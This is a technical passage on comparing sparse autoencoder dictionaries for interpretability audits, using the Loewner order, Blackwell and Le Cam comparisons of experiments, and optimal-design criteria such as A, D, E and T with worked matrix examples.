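When neither dictionary dominates, the difference matrix shows how much is at stake. Deshpande's Proposition 2 concerns two SAEs, one trained on squared error alone and the other with an added penalty on readout distortion. With $\mathcal{A}_M$ and $\mathcal{A}_D$ as their distortion matrices, let

$$Q = \mathcal{A}_M - \mathcal{A}_D .$$

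For a target $y$, the advantage of the second SAE is $y^\top Q y$. Over targets of length one, this advantage ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ to the largest. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, its absolute value is the greatest loss from switching to the second SAE.

The proof uses the eigenvectors of $Q$, which form a set of perpendicular axes. If $y$ has coordinates $c_i$ along these axes, then

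$$y^\top Q y = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2, \qquad \sum_i c_i^2 = 1 .$$

The advantage is thus a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it lies between the smallest and the largest, and it equals either one when $y$ is the corresponding eigenvector. For dictionaries $A$ and $C$ in the earlier 2-by-2 example, the eigenvalues of the difference were 1.5 and −0.5. The advantage of $A$ over $C$ on any frozen readout of length one is therefore between −0.5 and 1.5, where a negative value means $C$ is better.

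The proposition also covers averages. The second SAE has the lower weighted distortion exactly when $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y Q) > 0$. If $Q$ has eigenvalues of both signs, either SAE can have the lower distortion when all the weight is on a suitable eigenvector. The two stretched reconstructions from the previous section are the simplest case, with eigenvalues 0.037 and −0.037. A published average therefore shows which SAE is better only under the weighting it used, but the two extreme eigenvalues bound the difference in distortion under any other weighting.

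### From linear readouts to every decision

So far the audits have been linear readouts with squared error. An auditor may also want to raise an alarm above a threshold, or choose among several interventions with different costs. In one classical model, the Loewner order also determines which representation is better for these decisions.

In that model, an experimenter wants to learn about an unknown vector $\beta$. Each measurement is a known linear combination of the entries of $\beta$ plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Hansen and Torgersen (1974), in *Comparison of Linear Normal Experiments*, put the coefficients of each measurement in a column of a matrix $A$, so that $AA^\top$ is the information matrix up to the factor $1/\sigma^2$. A second experiment has the matrix $B$. If $\sigma^2$ is known, the first experiment is more informative than the second, meaning at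 least as good for every decision problem, if and only if

$$AA^\top - BB^\top \succeq 0 .$$

For one direction of this theorem, suppose the difference is positive semidefinite with rank $r$. Then it equals $CC^\top$ for some matrix $C$ with $r$ columns, and adding $r$ measurements to the second experiment, with the columns of $C$ as their coefficients, gives the information matrix $AA^\top$. When the noise variance is known, two experiments with the same information matrix are interchangeable, because the least-squares statistic $AX$, where $X$ is the list of measurements, contains all the evidence about $\beta$ and its distribution depends only on $AA^\top$. The first experiment is therefore worth as much as the second with the extra measurements. For the other direction, suppose both information matrices are invertible and the difference has a negative eigenvalue. Then the first experiment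 estimates some linear combination of the entries of $\beta$ less precisely than the second, so it does worse on the decision problem of estimating that combination.

If the variance is unknown, Hansen and Torgersen need a further condition on the numbers of measurements:

$$n_A \ge n_B + \operatorname{rank}(AA^\top - BB^\top).$$

Suppose two instruments each measure the same quantity once, one with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the other with $\sigma^2/4$. If $\sigma^2$ is known, adding noise of variance $3\sigma^2/4$ to the better instrument's reading gives it exactly the same distribution as the worse one's. If $\sigma^2$ is unknown, we don't know how much noise to add. The condition fails because 1 is less than $1+1$, and the two instruments are incomparable even though one is more precise.

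SAE errors need not fit this model. An SAE computes its reconstruction without randomness, so its error depends on the activation and on which features the encoder dropped. The error is also likely to be far from normally distributed, since missing a rare feature can cause a large error on a few tokens and none on the rest. This matters because assuming normality can drastically strengthen the conclusions, as Torgersen (1991) writes in *Comparison of linear models*.

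Variance alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a concept takes the value 0 or 1. One stand-in adds normal noise with variance 1. Another adds 10 or −10 with equal probability, which gives an error variance of 100. Every frozen linear readout does better with the first stand-in. Yet the second always reveals the concept's value, because it outputs 10 or −10 when the concept is 0 and 11 or −9 when it is 1. The quarter turn in the previous section had the same property without any randomness.

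### Simulating one representation from another

David Blackwell found a criterion that works without assuming normality or linearity. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) describes the problem he posed. A learner must choose an action, and the loss depends on the action and on a hidden variable. The learner can observe only one of two noisy signals about that variable, and the problem is to determine which signal it should prefer.

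Blackwell's answer uses garbling. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines signal $Q$ as a garbling of signal $P$ if a possibly random rule, whose only input is the output of $P$, produces an output with the same distribution as $Q$ for every value of the hidden variable. Blackwell proved that $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ if and only if every decision maker does at least as well with $P$ as with $Q$.

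If $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, then $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ for every audit, because anyone who holds $P$ can simulate $Q$ and act on the result. The converse is harder, and *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) proves it geometrically. A pattern of behaviour lists the chance of each action for each value of the hidden variable, and the patterns that a holder of $P$ can produce form a convex set. If $P$ can't simulate $Q$, then some pattern available with $Q$ lies outside that set, and a flat surface separates it from the set. The tilt of that surface assigns a payoff to each pair of action and hidden value, which defines a decision problem in which $Q$ beats $P$.

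The criterion immediately gives a few rankings of stand-ins. A raw activation dominates everything computed from it, and an SAE's code dominates its reconstruction. A TopK code that keeps the 32 largest entries dominates one from the same encoder that keeps only the 16 largest, because deleting the 16 smaller entries from the first produces the second. Usually, neither of two separately trained SAEs dominates the other. Both are deterministic, so one can simulate the other only if its output fully determines the other's. Banerjee and Montúfar remark that in practice "most channels are uncomparable".

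### How far one falls short

Blackwell's order can leave a pair unranked, and *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that even for a ranked pair it does not measure how much more informative one member is. Lucien Le Cam addressed both problems in 1964 with deficiency, the error that remains after the best attempt at simulation. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, adapt it to embedders, which are models that turn texts or molecules into vectors. For embedders $U$ and $V$ with a common input $x$, the deficiency is

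$$\delta(U \to V) = \inf_M \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \| M\circ U(\cdot\,|x) - V(\cdot\,|x) \|_{TV},$$

where $M$ ranges over all random rules that turn an output of $U$ into an imitation of $V$. The total variation distance, marked TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Deficiency runs from 0, for a perfect simulation, to 1. It has a direction, so $U$ may imitate $V$ well while $V$ imitates $U$ badly.

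Suppose that prompts are harmful or harmless and in English or French, with all four combinations equally common. One stand-in records only harmfulness, and the other records only language. Imitating the language record from the harmfulness record requires guessing, so each language gets probability ½ when the actual language should get probability 1. The deficiency is 0.5 in both directions.

For any classification task, the lowest error rate achievable with $U$ exceeds the lowest achievable with $V$ by at most the deficiency $\delta(U\to V)$. In the example, identifying the language from the harmfulness record reaches this limit, with an error rate of 50% instead of 0%. *On Experiments* (2025) presents the general result, the randomization theorem, which covers any bounded loss and reduces to Blackwell's theorem when the deficiency is zero. Banerjee and Montúfar use a variant that replaces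 total variation with an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences and simulates at the input of a channel instead of its output. For predictions scored by log loss, their variant exactly equals the gap in achievable loss.

Almost nobody can compute deficiency for real representations. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (Fosse, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) calls it intractable in practice because it uses the total variation distance. That distance also works poorly for deterministic simulations. If an SAE outputs a fixed vector for an activation and the simulation outputs a slightly different one, the distance is 1, the same as if the two vectors were very different.

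### Ranking embedders without labels

Darrin and colleagues start from the premise that two embedders are "generally not comparable". Their one supporting example is a pair of Gaussian embedders that observe the same quantity with different precision and an unknown noise level. This is the two-instrument case, which Hansen and Torgersen's condition already explains. The example proves that incomparable pairs exist, but not that they are common.

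Darrin and colleagues can't compute deficiency, so they estimate a substitute called information sufficiency, which needs no labels. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors of embedder $V$ and record the remaining uncertainty about those vectors. Then they fit a second model that predicts the vectors of $V$ from those of embedder $U$, and record the remaining uncertainty again. The reduction in uncertainty from the first model to the second measures how well $U$ can simulate $V$. The score for $U$ is the median of its reductions over all the other embedders in the pool, adjusted for the number of dimensions.

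They scored 34 text embedders this way and compared the ranking with average results on 56 tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90. For 28 models of molecules, on 31 tasks such as predicting toxicity and absorption, it was 0.94. The method works well for deciding which embedders to try first.

Correlations on single tasks are lower. For text, the rank correlation was 0.51 on classifying toxic conversations, 0.50 on the sentiment of tweets and 0.34 on one test of clustering medical preprints. The pool also makes a high average correlation easier to reach, since it runs from averaged word vectors with MTEB averages near 42 to a language model with 68. A single number can order embedders that differ this much in general quality. Two SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error are harder to rank, and a median over the pool can't show that each is better for some tasks.

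The score also depends on choices that act much like a task weighting. It predicted performance on sentiment tasks far better when Darrin and colleagues computed it on product reviews than on news articles. They list as a limitation that the score depends on the number and diversity of the available embedders. Adding a third candidate can change how the first two compare, as with the averaged metrics in the Othello study.

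### Information that is hard to extract

Blackwell's order assumes that the decision maker can use any rule, however complicated. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with this assumption using intercepted messages. An encrypted message can carry a lot of information, in the statistical sense, about an opponent's plans and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

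The objection becomes severe with a finite dataset. Suppose each of two SAEs gives every activation in the dataset a unique code. A lookup table can then convert either code to the activation, and the activation to the other code. Blackwell's order therefore treats both codes and the raw activations as equivalent on that dataset, however the SAEs have changed the directions a probe would use. Darrin and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when their score tracked performance less closely on clustering, reranking and text similarity than on classification. They attribute this to the fact that those tasks compare the vectors directly, while a classifier can learn to extract the relevant information.

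The usual reply is to restrict the reader, as Almudévar and Ortega do in their definition of similarity. *A Theory of Usable Information* fixes a family of predictors and measures how much a representation reduces their uncertainty about a target. This measure equals mutual information when the family is unrestricted, and the $R^2$ of a regression (the share of variance explained) under suitable restrictions. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that processing can increase usable information, even though it cannot create new information. A linear probe may therefore do better on an SAE's code than on the activation, a reversal that Blackwell's order rules out.

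Suppose the auditor uses only linear probes and refits them without a penalty, on many more tokens than the stand-in has entries. Let $P_U$ be the projection that maps any target to the predictions of the best linear probe on stand-in $U$. That probe's squared error on a target $y$ is $y^\top (I - P_U)\,y$, so $U$ is at least as accurate as $V$ on every target exactly when $P_U \succeq P_V$. This holds exactly when some linear map computes $V$ from $U$ on those tokens. This is Blackwell's criterion with "a linear map can compute it" in place of "some rule can simulate it".

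Economists have instead restricted the decisions. The Lehmann order, which *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) uses, covers only decisions whose payoffs satisfy a condition called single crossing. It keeps every ranking in Blackwell's order and adds more. Restricting the reader is riskier because it can reverse rankings as well as add them.

The right restriction on decoders depends on who will use the representation. An auditor who plans to run linear probes can ignore information that only a large network could extract. Someone who wants to certify that a representation has lost some private information needs the unrestricted order, which allows any decoder, because an attacker may use a stronger one.

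### Why most pairs are incomparable

Any two error values are comparable in one dimension, but in higher dimensions, one representation dominates another only if all eigenvalues of the difference matrix have the same sign. The matrix has one eigenvalue for each entry of the activation. Random matrix theory can be used to estimate how demanding this condition is.

Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, study symmetric $N\times N$ matrices with independent Gaussian entries, partly because physicists wanted to count the stable states in models of string theory. For large $N$, the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive falls as

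$$P_N \sim \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ln 3}{4}\,N^2\right) \approx \exp(-0.2747\,N^2).$$

The square arises because the eigenvalues of such matrices repel one another, like electric charges confined to a line. Normally about half are negative. Forcing them all above zero squeezes every pair closer together, and the number of pairs grows with $N^2$. Dean and Majumdar first derived the constant in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, where a simulation with matrices of size up to about 30 gave 0.2755.

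Two dictionaries are comparable if the eigenvalues are all positive or all negative, which doubles the probability. The small cases have exact values.

| Dimensions | Chance that a random difference is all of one sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | about $10^{-70{,}000}$ |

The last row uses only the leading term of the formula, so the exponent is approximate. More importantly, the difference between two real error matrices is not a random Gaussian matrix. One dictionary may be better trained, which shifts all the eigenvalues in its favour. In the Gaussian model with 768 dimensions, the random eigenvalues spread to about 39 times the standard deviation of a diagonal entry, so the average advantage per direction must be about that large before domination becomes likely. Real differences may also be concentrated in a few directions, which would make domination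 easier. Dean and Majumdar mention other kinds of random matrix for which the probability falls much more slowly, as an exponential in $N$ instead of $N^2$.

In the available measurements, no SAE was better than its counterpart for every audit. Deshpande computed $Q$ for three pairs of SAEs, on 128 groups of tokens per pair. In all 384 cases, the SAE trained to preserve readouts was better on average, but $Q$ had eigenvalues of both signs. The SAEs in each pair had closely matched reconstruction error, and all the measurements came from one layer of one small model. A good SAE might still be better than a very poor one for every audit.

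When two dictionaries are incomparable, no single error matrix sets the minimum standard for a third dictionary to be at least as good as both on every audit. That standard would be the greatest lower bound of the two error matrices in the Loewner order. *Maximal lower bounds in the Löwner order* (2016) states Richard Kadison's theorem that two symmetric matrices have a greatest lower bound only if they are comparable. In a table of benchmark scores, by contrast, the minimum standard always exists, because one can take the better score in each column.

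A small example shows what goes wrong. Let

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad L = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $I$ and $L$ lie below $P$ and below $R$, so a dictionary with either error matrix would satisfy the auditor. Nothing larger than $I$ lies below both, so $I$ is the only candidate for a greatest lower bound. But $L$ is not below $I$, because its error along the sum direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is 1.2 and $I$'s is 1. $P$ and $R$ both have an error of 1.5 along that direction, so requiring $I$ would be stricter than what the auditor asked for.

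Kadison called such an order an anti-lattice. In a lattice, every pair has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, and *Remarks on infimum and maximal lower bounds* (2026) describes an anti-lattice as being as far from a lattice as possible. Some orders on representations are lattices, however. Projections form a lattice when the bounds must also be projections. Perfectly calibrated predictors form one under Blackwell's order, according to *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*.

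People who need a single bound therefore have to pick one. Kyaw and Kelly (2026), in *Direct Informed Sampling on Riemannian Manifolds via Loewner Order Lower Bounds*, use a matrix below many others to speed up motion planning for robot arms. They rescale the space so that the current bound becomes the identity, replace every eigenvalue of the new matrix above 1 with 1, and undo the rescaling. For $P$ and $R$ this procedure returns $I$.

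The same difficulty arises for upper bounds. An auditor who does not know which of two dictionaries a colleague used would need an upper bound on both error matrices to guarantee an error level. *Tropical Kraus maps for optimal control of switched systems* (2017) shows that incomparable matrices have a continuum of minimal upper bounds, each of which minimizes $\operatorname{tr}(CX)$ over all upper bounds $X$ for some positive definite matrix $C$. For error matrices, $C$ is a task weighting, so the choice of minimal bound depends on how much each audit counts.

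## Which audits does each optimal-design criterion favour?

When neither of two dictionaries dominates, an auditor who must choose one has to reduce each error matrix to a number. Statisticians face the same problem when they plan experiments, and they name their scoring rules by letter (A, D, E and so on). Each rule suits a different kind of audit.

### From planning experiments to choosing dictionaries

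Suppose an experimenter wants to fit a straight line. The unknown intercept and slope form a vector $\theta$. A measurement at input $x$ has the expected value $f(x)\cdot\theta$, where $f(x)=(1,x)$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For measurements at $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with $f_i$ short for $f(x_i)$, the information matrix is

$$F = \frac{f_1f_1^\top+\dots+f_nf_n^\top}{\sigma^2} ,$$

and $F^{-1}$ is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimate. Both depend on where the experimenter measures but not on the results, so she can compare plans before she has any data. The noise need not be normal. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), it is enough that the model has the right mean and covariance.

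Ideally, one plan would have the largest information matrix in the Loewner order. Gazit, Ng and Suzuki (2019), in *Quantum process tomography via optimal design of experiments*, note that this happens only for very special models, so experimenters usually have to choose a scalarization. The choice can matter a lot. In one example from *Optimal experimental design*, a single sensor takes one measurement of a substance that spreads from an unknown source in a square and drifts towards one corner. The best sensor positions for locating the source are about 0.2 units from the centre. The best positions for predicting the later concentration at a given point are quite different and depend on that point.

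For a finished dictionary, the error matrix $V$ replaces $F^{-1}$, and the formulas still apply because they use only the matrix. An experimenter can adjust a plan gradually, but an auditor usually has to choose from a short list of dictionaries that someone else trained. Each criterion can still be used on such a list, but the restriction removes an assumption behind a well-known theorem that connects two of them.

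Take three dictionaries with the error matrices

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

(These letters no longer refer to the matrices of the previous section.) $P$ preserves the first coordinate almost perfectly and the second badly, $Q$ has the same moderate error in every direction, and $R$ lies in between. In each pair, one dictionary has the smaller error on the first coordinate and the other has the smaller error on the second, so no two are comparable.

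| Criterion | Score | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\operatorname{tr}V$ | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | R |
| c, first coordinate | $u^\top Vu$ | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | P |
| L, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$ | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.65 | P |
| I, inputs 0, 1, 2 | average of $f^\top Vf$ | 6.77 | 4.0 | 3.83 | R |
| G, inputs 0, 1, 2 | maximum of $f^\top Vf$ | 16.1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | Q |
| E | $\lambda_{\max}(V)$ | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | Q |
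| D | $\det V$ | 0.4 | 2.25 | 1 | P |
| T (larger is better) | $\operatorname{tr}V^{-1}$ | 10.25 | 1.33 | 2.5 | P |

### Averages: A, c, L and I

The A-criterion minimizes the trace of $V$, which is proportional to the average error over all readout directions. It suits an auditor who has many readouts, has no reason to favour any of them, and will accept a large error on a few in return for small errors on the rest. $R$ ranks first because moving from $R$ to $P$ reduces the error on the first coordinate by 0.4 but increases it on the second by 2.

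The c-criterion is for an auditor with one named concept, whose probe has weights $u$. It minimizes $u^\top Vu$ and ignores all other directions. Of the three dictionaries, $P$ is best for a concept along the first coordinate, $Q$ for one along the second, and $R$ for one along the sum direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. In the sum direction, the errors are 2.05 for $P$, 1.5 for $Q$ and 1.25 for $R$.

The c-score has to be computed from $V$ itself. The reciprocal of a diagonal entry of the information matrix understates the error when errors are correlated. In the opening 2-by-2 example, the first dictionary's $V$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so its information matrix has 2/3 on the diagonal. The reciprocal is 1.5, but the error on the first coordinate is 2. The lower figure would be right only if the auditor already knew the error on the second coordinate and could use it to correct the first.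 Gazit and colleagues discuss the same issue for experiments with nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that the experimenter doesn't care about but can't ignore.

The L-criterion suits audits that cover a list of concepts. If probe $u_i$ has weight $w_i$, the task weighting is $W=\sum_i w_i u_iu_i^\top$ and the score is $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$. With a weight of 0.9 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second, $P$ ranks first, even though it is the worst of the three on the second coordinate.

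After fitting a line, an experimenter may want to predict the response at new inputs. The prediction at $x$ has variance $f(x)^\top F^{-1}f(x)$, and the I-criterion averages this variance over the inputs of interest. Dictionaries have an analogue when the readout depends on the input. For example, the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to refuse may differ from prompt to prompt, so each prompt has its own vector $f(x)$. The analogy is loose because $V$ averages errors over all tokens. This makes $f^\top Vf$ the readout's average squared error over the whole dataset, and the error on the prompt that gave $f$ could be much larger.

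In the table, the inputs are 0, 1 and 2. The readout at input $x$ is $(1,x)$, so the error there is the first diagonal entry plus $x^2$ times the second. $R$ has a slightly lower average error than $Q$.

All four criteria have the form $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$. *CVXSADes* (2024) treats A, c and I as a single family by writing $W=CC^\top$ for a fixed matrix $C$. For I, *Computing exact D-optimal designs by mixed integer second-order cone programming* (Sagnol and Harman, 2013) sets $W$ to the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ over the inputs. An auditor who can write down $W$ therefore needs only the formula $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$.

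### Worst cases: E and G

The E-criterion minimizes the largest eigenvalue of $V$, which is the error on the worst readout of length one. It suits an auditor who is worried about untested questions. $Q$ ranks first because its error on these readouts is at most 1.5, while the error of $R$ reaches 2 and that of $P$ reaches 4.

The E-score is also the worst average error over all ways of weighting the audits:

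$$\lambda_{\max}(V) = \max_{W\succeq0,\ \operatorname{tr}W=1}\operatorname{tr}(WV).$$

To see why, we can write $W=\sum_i w_iu_iu_i^\top$, where the $u_i$ are unit eigenvectors of $W$ and the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Then $\operatorname{tr}(WV)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i^\top Vu_i$ is a weighted average of errors on single readouts, which is largest when all the weight is on the worst readout. E is therefore the right criterion for someone who knows nothing about the weights and wants protection against the least favourable ones.

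The E-score ignores every direction except the worst. A dictionary with errors of 0.01 and 1.5 would tie with $Q$, although it is at least as good on every readout and far better on the first coordinate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the worst direction may also be one that no concept uses. The G-criterion is less extreme because it takes the largest error only over a given list of inputs. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 it selects $Q$, because the readout $(1,2)$ puts four times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first. The I-criterion selected $R$ for the same three inputs.

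The E-score may hardly separate the candidates. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (2026) reports a test in which software optimized an experiment separately for each of four criteria, then scored each plan on all four. The E-scores differed by only about 0.03 orders of magnitude, or 7%. The plan optimized for E had a better A-score than the plan optimized for A, so the search for the best A-plan evidently stopped too early. An auditor with a short list of dictionaries can avoid this failure by scoring all of them.

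The fourth criterion in that test, a modified version of E, favours equal error in every direction. It is usually the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 40 for $P$, 1 for $Q$ and 4 for $R$. This is a poor way to choose a dictionary, because one with an error of 100 in every direction would get a perfect score of 1 and beat $R$, which has a smaller error on every readout.

### Joint estimation: D

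The D-criterion minimizes the determinant of $V$, which for Gaussian errors with mean zero selects the error ellipsoid with the smallest volume. It therefore suits an auditor who wants to estimate many features jointly, for example when reading a whole profile of a prompt at once. Only proportional changes matter, so reducing an error from 4 to 2 is worth as much as reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1. Compared with $R$, $P$ has a fifth of the error on the first coordinate and twice the error on the second, so its determinant is 2.5 times smaller.

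The determinant is also linked to information in Shannon's sense, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, *Optimal experimental design* gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about $\theta$ as

$$\tfrac12\left(\log\det\Gamma_{\text{before}}-\log\det\Gamma_{\text{after}}\right),$$

where the two matrices are the covariances of $\theta$ before and after the experiment. If $P$ and $Q$ were the "after" matrices for the same activations, $P$ would leave $\tfrac12\log_2(2.25/0.4)\approx1.25$ bits less uncertainty per token. Real reconstruction errors aren't Gaussian, so for an SAE this is only a rough guide.

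An auditor who is looking for weaknesses should be wary of D. For $k$ dimensions,

$$(\det V)^{1/k}=\min_{W\succ0,\ \det W=1}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(WV)}{k},$$

which follows from the fact that an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean. The minimum occurs when $W$ is proportional to $V^{-1}$. In other words, the D-score evaluates each dictionary under the weighting that flatters it most, within the limit on the determinant. For $P$, that weighting puts 6.3 on the first coordinate and 0.16 on the second, where $P$ does badly. The E-criterion does the reverse, with its own limit on the weights.

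The determinant is also unreliable in high dimensions. If a dictionary makes no error in one direction, the determinant is zero, the best possible score, however large its errors are in other directions. The determinant is also zero when an auditor estimates $V$ from fewer tokens than an activation has entries. *Optimal experimental design* describes a version that helps with both problems by minimizing $\det(C^\top VC)$, where the columns of $C$ are the readouts of interest. For ten named concepts, this is the determinant of a 10-by-10 matrix, and errors in unrelated directions don't affect it.

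### Rewarding what is already well kept: T

The T-criterion maximizes $\operatorname{tr}V^{-1}$, the trace of the information matrix. This differs from the A-criterion because, as *Optimal experimental design* warns, maximizing the trace of a matrix is not equivalent to minimizing the trace of its inverse. $P$ scores 10.25, of which 10 comes from the first coordinate. Reducing the error there from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the score by 10, while making the second coordinate completely unreadable would lower it by only 0.25.

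In the straight-line experiment with inputs between −1 and 1, each measurement adds $1+x^2$ to the trace of the information matrix (taking $\sigma^2=1$). Taking every measurement at $x=1$ therefore maximises the T-score, but measurements at a single input can't separate the intercept from the slope. Taking half the measurements at $x=-1$ and half at $x=1$ would give the same T-score and determine both.

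There is still a case for using T. In nonlinear models, the information matrix depends on the unknown parameters, and *Optimal experimental design* cites work showing that averaging its trace over a prior can be justified on both information-theoretic and decision-theoretic grounds. For dictionaries, T suits a user who will rely only on what the dictionary preserves very well, such as someone who needs a few highly accurate readouts and doesn't mind which ones they are. It is a poor choice for safety audits that look for blind spots.

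### One family from T to E

Pukelsheim (1987), in *Information Increasing Orderings in Experimental Design Theory*, places T, D, A and E in a single family. Let $C=V^{-1}$ be an information matrix with $k$ rows. The score of order $p$ is

$$\phi_p(C)=\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}C^p}{k}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1,$$

and larger is better. It is a generalized mean of the eigenvalues of $C$. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary average, which gives T. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives D. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which ranks dictionaries as A does, and as $p$ falls to $-\infty$ it becomes the smallest eigenvalue, which gives E. The lower the exponent, the more the poorly kept directions count.

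| Exponent $p$ | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (T) | 5.13 | 0.67 | 1.25 | P |
| 0 (D) | 1.58 | 0.67 | 1.00 | P |
| −1 (A) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.80 | R |
| −2 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.69 | R |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Q |
| −∞ (E) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Q |

$Q$ has the same score at every $p$ because its two eigenvalues are equal. The other two scores fall with $p$, and the score of $P$, whose eigenvalues are the most unequal, falls the most.

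To find where the winner changes, write $q=-p$. For positive $q$, the best dictionary is the one with the smallest sum of eigenvalues of $V$ raised to the power $q$. $P$ and $R$ tie when

$$0.1^q+4^q=0.5^q+2^q,$$

which gives $q\approx0.34$. $R$ and $Q$ tie when $0.5^q+2^q=2\cdot1.5^q$, at $q\approx2.26$. The winner is therefore $P$ for exponents above −0.34, $R$ between −0.34 and −2.26, and $Q$ below that. Nothing about the dictionaries changes along the way. An auditor who can't decide on a letter can at least compute these switching points and see how firmly a choice depends on the exponent.

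Pukelsheim sets three conditions for a measure of information. It should never be negative, and should be positive when every direction carries some information. It should double when the information matrix doubles. It should be concave, so that the measure of a mixture is at least the corresponding average of the separate measures. Together these conditions guarantee that a larger matrix in the Loewner order never gets a lower score. Every member of the family satisfies them, so none can rank a dominated dictionary above the one that dominates it. The eigenvalue ratio in the Pyomo.DoE test fails the second condition, since doubling a matrix leaves the ratio unchanged.

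### Why units matter

Suppose someone rescales the activations so that the first coordinate is three times as large. All errors on it triple, and their squares grow ninefold:

$$P'=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Q'=\begin{pmatrix}13.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\quad R'=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | P | Q | R | Best before | Best after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 15 | 6.5 | R | P |
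| E | 4 | 13.5 | 4.5 | Q | P |
| D | 3.6 | 20.25 | 9 | P | P |

The dictionaries hold the same information as before, but $P$ is now best under both A and E. If the second coordinate were tripled instead, $Q$ would be best under A, with a trace of 15, compared with 18.5 for $R$ and 36.1 for $P$. Any of the three dictionaries can therefore be best under A, depending on the choice of units.

The A- and E-criteria depend on the choice of units because they treat all readouts of length one alike, and changing the units changes which readouts have length one. Tripling the first coordinate has the same effect on A as weighting the two coordinates 9 to 1, which gives the L-criterion from the first table. The c-, L-, I- and G-criteria are defined by named probes, so they avoid this problem if the auditor rescales those probes along with the activations, because each probe then gives the same output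 as before.

The ranking under D is unaffected by units for a different reason. If a linear map $T$ changes the units, $V$ becomes $TVT^\top$ and its determinant is multiplied by $(\det T)^2$, which is the same for every dictionary. Pukelsheim shows that, up to a constant factor, D is the only one of his information measures that no volume-preserving change of coordinates affects. The drawback is that weights have no effect on the ranking either. Weighting one coordinate a thousand times more than another multiplies every determinant by the same number, so an auditor can only express a preference under D by leaving directions out.

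Activations can be measured in several plausible units. Raw units reflect the scale the model happened to learn. Whitening rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, so an error counts in proportion to how much of the variation it destroys. A third option uses the model's output map. Xiao and Wilson treat the last two as separate corrections, because a direction's share of the variance in the logits depends on both the variance of the activations along it and the square of the factor by which the output map stretches it. Whitening removes the effect of the activation variance, and undoing the stretching removes the effect of the output map.

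Deshpande divides all activations by one overall scale before training his SAEs. This multiplies every error matrix by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking under any of these criteria.

### Where the usual scores fall

Mean squared error (MSE) is the A-criterion. Normalized MSE gives the same ranking, because it divides by the total variance, which is the same for every dictionary tested on the same data.

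Output KL is closer to L. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is closely related to loss recovered: on text sampled from the model itself, the expected rise in cross-entropy equals the average KL. For a small reconstruction error $e$ at an activation $x$, *FishBack* (2026), which is about steering models, uses the standard approximation that KL is half a quadratic form. In terms of activations,

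$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top G(x)\,e,\qquad G(x)=J^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\right)J .$$

The formula for $G$ comes from Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*. The vector $\pi$ lists the next-token probabilities, and the Jacobian $J$ records how fast each logit changes as the activation moves. The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the prediction, and $J$ carries it back to the layer under study. If $G(x)$ were the same matrix $G$ for every token, the average KL would be

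$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(GV),$$

an L-score whose weighting comes from the model instead of the auditor.

This weighting suits someone who wants the model to behave the same after the replacement, but it is less suitable for finding hidden information. As Zaher and colleagues point out, some directions have no local effect on the prediction, and $G$ gives them zero weight. If a dictionary dropped a concept that the model represents but does not currently act on, its output KL would hardly change, though its mean squared error would rise.

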